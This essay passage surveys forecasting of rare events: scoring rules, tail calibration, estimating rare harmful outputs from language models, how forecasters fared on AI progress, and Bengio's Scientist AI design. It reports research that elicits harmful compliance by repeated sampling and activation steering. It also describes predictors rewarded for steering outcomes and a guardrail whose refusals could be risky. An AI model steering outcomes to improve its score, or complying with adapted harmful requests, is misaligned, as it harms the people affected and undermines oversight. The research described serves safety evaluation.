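Redundancy has a similar limit. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million uses if their failures were independent. But experiments found that programs written by separate teams tend to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Without evidence about how dependent the failures are, *R-BED* permits only the bound for the better program alone, which is 1 in 1,000.

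Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that engineers can now simulate far longer tests. They point out that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment can be trusted and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, since what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

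Mathematical proof can reduce the number of tests needed. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails no more than once in a billion runs takes three billion runs without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines testing with proofs that a program behaves correctly on part of its inputs. If a proof covers 99.9% of real use, three million runs without a failure on the rest are enough. But a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993, and that description may be wrong.

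### Scoring a tiny probability

A proper scoring rule can't make up for a shortage of events. Suppose the real chance of an accident is 1% and the forecast is 0.01%, a hundred times too low. The error adds (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, to the expected Brier penalty. It adds

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036

to the expected log penalty. (The unit is the nat, which means that the logarithm is a natural one.)

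Both figures are averages, and a short test is unlikely to come close to them. When no accident happens, the forecast of 0.01% gets a slightly better score than the correct forecast of 1%. The correct forecast makes up the difference only on the one question in 100 with an accident. The table gives the chance that the wrong forecast gets the better total score.

| Independent questions | Brier score | Log score |
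|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 0.3% |

The log score identifies the better forecast sooner because one accident outweighs about 460 questions without one, compared with about 200 under the Brier score. But neither rule is much use with only a few dozen questions. If both the real chance and the forecast were a hundred times smaller, reaching the same reliability would take about a hundred times as many questions.

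*The problem with the Brier score* raises another objection, that the score can favor a forecast that wrongly rules out an event. If the real chance is 10%, a forecast of 0 is off by 10 points and a forecast of 25% is off by 15, so the forecast of 0 has the better expected Brier score. The log score would give the forecast of 0 an infinite penalty if the event occurred, which happens one time in ten. The paper concludes that nobody can trust the Brier score to choose between forecasts.

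That goes too far. The Brier score gives every decision threshold equal weight, and the forecast of 0 misleads people over a narrower range of thresholds than the forecast of 25% does. Equal weight is reasonable for some users, but not for the operators of a chemical plant who should take precautions against a 1% risk.

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends calculating, before anyone looks at the outcomes, whether the expected amount of data would be enough to distinguish between the forecasts. Its examples include events with a chance of 1 in 1,000 and tests with 2,000 to 20,000 cases.

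### The forecaster's dilemma

Uneventful cases carry little information, but they still need to be scored. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, always predicting a disaster becomes a good strategy, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). Forecasters are often judged this way in public debate. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the scientists were eventually acquitted.

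They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance. A second, the "extremist", knew the same things but added two and a half standard deviations to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the first forecaster. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12.

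Real forecasts of US economic growth showed a similar reversal. Over all quarters from 1985 to mid-2011, a flexible model had a better log score than a simple one (0.83 against 1.04, where lower is better). On roughly the tenth of quarters with the weakest growth, the simple model looked better (1.63 against 2.02).

Keeping all the cases but giving disasters extra weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a tester multiplies the Brier penalty by 100 whenever an accident happens. A forecaster who believes the chance is 1% and reports q then expects a penalty of

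100 × 0.01 × (1 − q)² + 0.99 × q²

This is lowest at q = 1/1.99, or about 50%, so the rule rewards a fiftyfold exaggeration. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that even sorting cases by outcome before evaluating them introduces a bias. Sorting by the forecast, or by anything else known beforehand, avoids this bias.

### Weighted scores

Weighted scoring rules can emphasise extremes and still reward honesty. They apply to forecasts that give a probability of exceeding each possible level of a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for all the levels. A threshold-weighted version counts only the high levels, such as those above 50 mm. Every day is still scored, including dry ones, and the rule stays proper because each Brier score is proper. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a version that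 counted only levels above the 95th percentile gave the honest forecaster 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

But if no outcome exceeds the threshold, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecaster gave to exceeding it, and the forecaster who gave the least wins. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution in which extremes were fairly common. As they raised the threshold, two of the weighted scores more often favoured a forecaster who underestimated the extremes. Overall, they found that weighted scores were little better than ordinary ones at telling forecasters apart.

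### What no score can separate

Even unlimited data leave a theoretical problem. A forecast's tail is the set of probabilities it gives to ever more extreme outcomes, and the tail is heavier when those probabilities shrink more slowly as the outcomes get larger. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that a forecast can have a much heavier tail than the truth and still have an expected score as close to the best possible as one likes. This holds for every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, including the weighted ones.

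The proof mixes a small share of a heavy-tailed forecast into the true one. As that share shrinks towards zero, the expected score approaches the best possible. But however small the share is, the heavy-tailed forecast eventually dominates the tail, because the true probabilities shrink faster than its own.

Suppose the chance that an accident costs more than x million dollars is e⁻ˣ, and a forecaster mixes in a 0.1% share of a heavier-tailed distribution in which the chance is 1/(1 + x)². The forecast chance of a loss above $20 million is then about 2.3 in a million, instead of the true 2 in a billion. This thousandfold error worsens the expected log score by at most 0.001 nats. The opposite mistake, leaving out the heavy part when the mixture is the truth, is more dangerous and just as hard to detect. It worsens the expected score by less than 0.0002 nats.

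Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scoring rules together doesn't avoid the problem. Under the theorem, a strictly proper rule still gives the truth a better expected score, though the advantage can be tiny. Brehmer and Strokorb also point out that people often need a less extreme quantity, such as the loss that only one accident in 1,000 will exceed, and scores can assess forecasts of that. With enough accidents, a tester could also score forecasts of whether a loss will exceed $20 million.

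### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly, in two parts. The first compares the number of outcomes above a high threshold with the number the forecasts implied. The second checks whether those outcomes exceeded the threshold by as much as the forecasts implied. For example, half of them should be above the median that the forecasts gave for outcomes over the threshold.

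They applied the checks to 81,548 next-day forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe. Two statistical methods corrected the same weather model but assumed different distributions of rainfall. Both produced forecasts that looked calibrated overall. The method that assumed a logistic distribution had an average score about 1% better, but it gave far too little probability to heavy rain. The other method used a distribution designed for extremes and was much more reliable for heavy rain, so choosing by the average score would have meant picking the wrong method for flood warnings.

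The checks still need extreme outcomes. The highest threshold was 15 mm, which about 0.5% of days exceed, so the test had roughly 400 such cases. Nearby stations often record the same storm, but the formal tests treated the stations as independent. Rainfall of 15 mm is also far from a disaster, and the record can't show whether a method that works at 15 mm will work at 150 mm. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a penalty for tail errors to the training of a forecasting model, but the model can still learn only from the extremes in its data.

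### Extrapolating from behaviour that is less rare

Testers have more options with a system they can run repeatedly, such as a language model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times.

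In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such small probabilities to predict failures that a test has not yet produced. They call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability, p. In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of a specified dangerous answer directly from the model's output probabilities. A request that the model would almost always refuse therefore gave them a number such as one in a million instead of zero.

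Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should rise by equal steps each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the score changes in equal steps, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, to 2.67 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should therefore succeed about 1.7% of the time, although none in the test came close to that rate.

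Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some predictions were very far off. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a curve fitted to all the requests instead of only the riskiest.

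The forecasts assume that requests in the test come from the same distribution as those in real use, but people who want dangerous information may adapt their requests to whatever works. The experiments also went no further than about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. Suppose one request in 100,000 is of a kind that always succeeds. A test with 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of including none of these, and in that case the line through its ten highest scores would not account for them.

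Angell and colleagues found a way to measure the probabilities themselves with fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 samples from the original model with no harmful answers would show only that the probability was below 0.6%. But innocuous changes of wording could shift a request's probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

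Another approach estimates the probability of rare behaviour in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied it to models that sometimes write extremely long answers. The method finds the length that the longest tenth of answers exceed, generates more prompts that lead to answers at least that long, and repeats the process. After five stages, the probability of an answer exceeding the latest length is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. An estimate could take as few as 200 answers. However, the estimates varied substantially with the method of generating random prompts, and Eshra and colleagues recommend using them to compare models rather than to predict how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

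## How did well-calibrated forecasters do on AI progress?

A tester can put the same request to a language model 10,000 times, but nobody can rerun a technological breakthrough to check a forecast of it. AI progress is the best-documented test of how well strong forecasters predict such one-time events, because many of them gave probabilities years in advance and some of their questions have now resolved.

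### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts. They discussed the questions in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others.

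By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to four milestones that AI systems later reached. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), the MMLU exam and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

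| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four because they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but the same expectation made them less accurate on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

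Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

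### Equal records and different estimates of extinction

The tournament's organisers had hoped accuracy on short-term questions would help show whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust. The groups disagreed sharply about the long term. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives their estimates for AI, and the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their estimates for all causes combined. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

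| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The groups were equally accurate on resolved questions, so their accuracy is no reason to prefer one column over the other. Comparing individuals doesn't help either, because their short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of any long-term risk.

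The experts did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions, which is a reason to listen to them about how fast AI will advance. But the two groups also disagreed about what advanced AI would do. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. They could take AGI to mean AI that cheaply replaces human labour. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. By their own estimates, superforecasters who had underestimated AI progress should have worried more than they did. But the experts' median was still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

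Waiting a few years won't settle the disagreement. Superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance, and AI experts gave it 0.35%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome a probability of 99.99% and the experts 99.65%, which favours the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

The estimates themselves are also in doubt. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, readers pointed out that 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which is unusually concerned about extinction. About half of the experts also dropped out. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants,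 but nobody had tested this.

### From benchmarks to a Millennium Prize problem

In 2025 the institute began asking a new panel about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel that August, compared its forecasts with what happened. He had expected more progress than most panelists on two difficult benchmarks, FrontierMath (mathematics) and LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), but still too little. The table also includes the time horizon from METR, a research organisation. The time horizon here is the length of software task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that an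 AI system completes 80% of the time.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd 32%, most panelists lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd 23%, most panelists lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | Medians of 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

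The time-horizon forecasts went out of date especially quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the survey opened on April 20, when the record was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Participants had expected a gain of about that size to take until the end of the year.

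Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. LEAP (2025) reports that the median expert in the panel's August and September 2025 survey gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially assisting in solving one, by 2040. Todd cites an earlier survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

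According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. By early December, AI-assisted work had solved several of the problems, though nobody had received the prize money (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026).

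A forecast's success can depend on the wording of the question. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the question could stay open long after mathematicians accept a solution. Its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. On another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance in November 2025. That is compatible with 5% for 2026, because someone could think AI has a good chance of solving the next problem but expect it to take years.

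Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

### How much can a few surprises prove?

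Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, but adds that some experts see no problem. Even good forecasters should sometimes be surprised. Suppose each of the tournament's 38 resolved questions had one possible outcome with a 2.3% chance, and the questions were independent. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would then have a 59% chance of seeing at least one of those outcomes happen, so the Olympiad result alone is not strong evidence of poor calibration.

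The Olympiad question, which asked when AI would win gold, also has the bias that Lehmann found in forecasts of events without a fixed date. It resolved by mid-2025 only because AI had won gold by then.

Four surprises in the same direction are harder to dismiss than one, but how much harder depends on how closely the outcomes are related. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be about 1 in 43, which is the 2.3% probability of the least likely outcome.

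The same problem affects the comparison between the two groups. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives a result about 65 times higher for the experts, or about 17 times higher without the Olympiad. But if all the outcomes depended on one underlying fact, such as whether larger models would keep improving at the same rate, we should count that fact only once. Any one of the four outcomes favours the experts by a factor of two to four.

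The misses may well have a common cause, because the same general-purpose models took most of these tests and an improvement in training could raise several scores at once. Todd attributes many of the later misses to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the older trend and the newer one, which was a reasonable hedge but made several of them too low when the faster trend continued.

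Todd also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, a comparable improvement from 10% may take it to 20%, but someone who adds two points each time will predict 12%. This mistake could affect forecasts on many subjects, and Todd reports that correcting it and giving the new trend more weight made later forecasts more accurate.

Alexander chose the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem as an example after the problem was solved, which makes it weaker evidence that forecasters were too pessimistic about AI. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that forecasters were so pessimistic that half of the events they gave 5% would happen. If the question had been chosen in advance, the solution would raise that 10% to about 53%. But among 20 independent events that each have a 5% chance, at least one will happen 64% of the time, and a critic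 can then pick that one as the example.

A fairer test would choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. Dawid's theorem suggests how, because it lets a critic select forecasts by any rule that uses only earlier information. For example, a critic who learned of the Olympiad result in July 2025 could decide to check every later forecast of AI capabilities. The time-horizon forecasts and the 5% for a Millennium problem would both count against the forecasters. They had also had a chance to learn from their earlier misses by then, so a common cause is a weaker excuse for repeating them. But nobody seems to have scored the full list of those forecasts, and two prominent misses can't substitute for it.

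### Surveys that came closer

Some earlier AI forecasts looked much better. In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander judged the median forecasts "just right". Six milestones came earlier than expected and six later, and only one fell outside the experts' 90% range.

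Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. When Alexander graded it in mid-2023, nine milestones had happened earlier than the new median forecasts and none had happened on time or later. This count is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks, because every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so any milestone that had already happened was bound to be early.

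A better measure is how many of the 32 milestones happened before the date by which the experts gave them even a 10% chance. Eight did, and we would expect at most about three if the experts were calibrated, though the milestones were not independent. Some had already happened before the survey, which may have confused people, but ChatGPT met five more within about three months. The experts had expected those five to take four to ten years.

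The success of the 2016 survey may have been partly luck. Alexander found that the median forecast date moved back by three years over the six years between the surveys. Many respondents may have picked a delay that sounded reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, such as six years, without a detailed view of how AI would develop. This would make them look accurate in 2016 and far too slow in 2022. The answers were also inconsistent. Experts in 2016 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061, but the median forecast for automating every occupation was 2138.

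The results of a more recent survey were mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. The AI Digest had recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
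|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

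These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance. Their worst financial error was on revenue, which grew nearly fivefold when many had assumed it would double or triple. The survey's starting figure for revenue was already several months out of date, which may explain part of that error.

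On FrontierMath, this group predicted 40% for the end of 2025, while most of the institute's panel, answering later, predicted less than 32% for the end of 2026. It was therefore possible to forecast the benchmark, at least for people who followed AI closely. Within the group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, so the group's success in a fast year doesn't seem to come from enthusiasts always expecting fast progress.

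Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people who predicted AI capabilities well mostly did so by taking steady trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. This fits the tournament, where a simple trend beat individual forecasters. Nardo thinks the same people have done worse on politics and culture. Skill at political forecasting might not transfer to AI either, because someone who has learned that dramatic change is rare and that most crises pass will do well on most political questions but may give too little weight to a rapid trend in technology.

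Strong forecasters still know something about AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts clearly beat the formula that Dawid's simple rain forecaster uses, by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the AI questions. The lead may be smaller on the AI questions simply because they were harder, and 56 is a small sample.

From 2022 to 2026, forecasters with excellent results on other subjects repeatedly gave too little probability to rapid gains in AI capabilities. Selective choice of examples can't explain all of these misses, because the tournament and the panel set their questions in advance. Readers therefore have some reason to raise a low forecast for a new AI capability. There is no reliable rule for how far to raise it, since the misses may amount to only a few independent errors. There is also no basis for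 applying the same correction to the risk of extinction.

Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

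## Can a predictor be trained towards truth without being rewarded for steering outcomes?

Investors and governments read forecasts of AI progress, so a confident forecast of a breakthrough could attract the money that makes it happen. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes the chance of the event it predicts. Such a forecast can also make the event less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition early in order to prevent it.

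This influence becomes a hazard when the forecaster is rewarded for a good score. Suppose depositors read a newspaper's forecast of whether their bank will collapse. If the forecast is 50%, enough of them withdraw their money to make the chance of collapse 50%. If it is 95%, many more do, and the chance becomes 95%. Both forecasts are honest, and over many similar banks both would be perfectly calibrated. An honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower is better, so the score is 0.25 for 50% and 0.0475 for 95%. Training for good scores therefore rewards the forecaster for making events near-certain. In this case it would learn to announce 95%, and the bank would almost certainly collapse.

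The proof that proper scoring rules reward honesty doesn't apply when a prediction can influence the outcome, because the proof assumes that the chance of the event is fixed. Most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956.

### Scoring forecasts that affect the outcome

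Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied how far such a forecaster would depart from honesty. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct once people have reacted to it. In their own bank example, a forecast of p makes the chance of a bank run

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those three forecasts come true. The table compares them with a forecast of 100%, which doesn't come true.

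| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, although that forecast is about five points too high.

Exaggeration can pay even when there is only one honest answer. If a forecast of p makes the real chance f, the expected Brier score is

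(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

Suppose 70% is the only forecast that matches the real chance it produces, and each extra point on the forecast raises the real chance by 0.2 points. A forecast slightly above 70% increases the first term very little, because that term is the square of the small gap between the forecast and the real chance. The second term falls by more, because the event becomes more predictable. The best score comes from a forecast of about 77%, which makes the real chance about 71%.

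Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when forecasts can affect outcomes, every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where an honest forecast doesn't get the best score. They also showed that if the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is chosen at random, then under fairly mild conditions, an honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% has probability zero of getting the best score.

For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can make the forecast error as small as we like, provided the forecaster's influence is limited, but they are impractical because they penalise errors so unevenly. Suppose each point on the forecast moves the real chance by half a point, and we want forecasts to be within one point of the truth. An exponential rule that achieves this penalises a small error near 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%, so a model trained on it might learn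 very little about questions near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule this precise has a similar imbalance.

With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the forecast's error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the real probabilities. An error of seven percentage points on each of two outcomes would produce that distance. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model also includes audits.

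Developers can instead change the training procedure by holding the outcomes of an earlier forecast fixed, training the next forecast to match them, and repeating. No forecast then gets credit for outcomes it caused, and under suitable conditions the process settles on a forecast that matches the outcomes it produces. But the starting point determines which one. In the bank example, a process that starts at 50% ends at 10%, while one that starts at 70% ends at 90%. An arbitrary starting point can therefore cause a bank run even though the training doesn't reward one.

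In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes removing this choice by having the system report a range. Suppose a startup has a 40% chance of success if the system declines to answer, and publishing a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would make that forecast correct. We start at 40%, work out what the chance of success would be if that figure were published, and repeat with each new figure until we reach 10%. Under Heitzig's assumptions, the system should then report "10% to 40%". A fixed rule determines the range, so the system cannot favour one future over another. The drawback is a vaguer answer, and a variant that includes all three self-fulfilling forecasts would report "10% to 90%".

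### How Scientist AI separates prediction from steering

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 Scientist AI design lets the system's answers affect the world but keeps those effects out of its training. First, a program marks each record in the data as either a factual observation, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a statement that someone made, with its source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a true record that the society made this claim in 2025.

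Whenever someone claims X, the network must also estimate whether X is true. This is meant to teach it to distinguish what is true from what people say, so that a user can ask about either. Much human writing is meant to persuade or deceive, and a network that only learned to imitate it might learn to persuade or deceive too. The paper specifies what the marking has to achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

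Training then minimises an objective J, with

J(P_n) = 0 and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

Q stands for the network's answers and P_n for the posterior, so the objective reaches zero only if the network gives the Bayesian answer to every query. Suppose P_n gives a bank a 30% chance of collapsing next year. The best answer is then 30% whether or not the bank later collapses, so causing a collapse does not improve the network's score. Nobody can compute P_n directly, so a practical objective has to approach it indirectly, as the earlier check between a sampler and an estimator does.

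Bengio and colleagues also ban any training signal that rewards, penalises or ranks a network based on the real or predicted consequences of its released answers. Developers can't use those consequences to choose between saved versions of the network either. One way to comply is to split the objective in two. The first part fits beliefs about causes to the data, and the second derives forecasts from those beliefs, with a block that stops errors in the forecasts from changing the beliefs.

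The network still has to predict the effects of its own answers. The design treats an answer as an action imposed from outside, so an engineer can ask how likely the bank is to collapse if the system answers 95%. The answer can change the network's predictions about the future but not its beliefs about the past. Otherwise, the network might treat its own answer as evidence that the bank was already in trouble.

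A separate program, the scaffold, looks for an answer that would still be correct after its release. If there are several, it chooses by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. When 50% and 95% would both be correct for the first bank, it could choose 50% because releasing that answer makes a collapse less likely. This is a form of steering, but it happens in code that people can inspect, outside the trained network.

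The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. If the bank collapses after the system answers, developers may add the collapse to a larger dataset for a new run, where it is one more observation to explain.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

Before releasing an answer, the system asks Q for the chance of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if

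ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld) ≥ α

The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, and the designers choose the threshold α. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a recipe will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that the recipe will work and a 30% chance that releasing this number will cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the number would raise the odds of harm more than fortyfold, a log-odds difference of 3.7, and the system would return "noprediction".

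Because the rule compares odds, it is much stricter about rare harms than common ones. With α = 0.1, it would block an answer that raised a risk from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million but allow one that raised it from 20% to 21.5%. The design rounds the smallest probabilities up to a fixed minimum, so increases below that minimum don't count. Designers who want to limit the number of victims would need a second rule for harms that are already common.

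The guardrail also rests on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. That is reasonable when someone requests a toxin recipe, but not when a doctor needs an answer in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

### The accuracy argument

The guardrail is useful only if Q is close to P_n, especially when Q is confident. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a property called epistemic caution. For a number ρ between 0 and 1, the network fails on a query if

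Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P_n < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while P_n > ρ

With ρ = 0.1, a failure means giving a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Training produces ρ-epistemic caution if the system's failure rate on the queries it receives in use falls towards zero as training continues. The network is epistemically cautious if this holds for every ρ.

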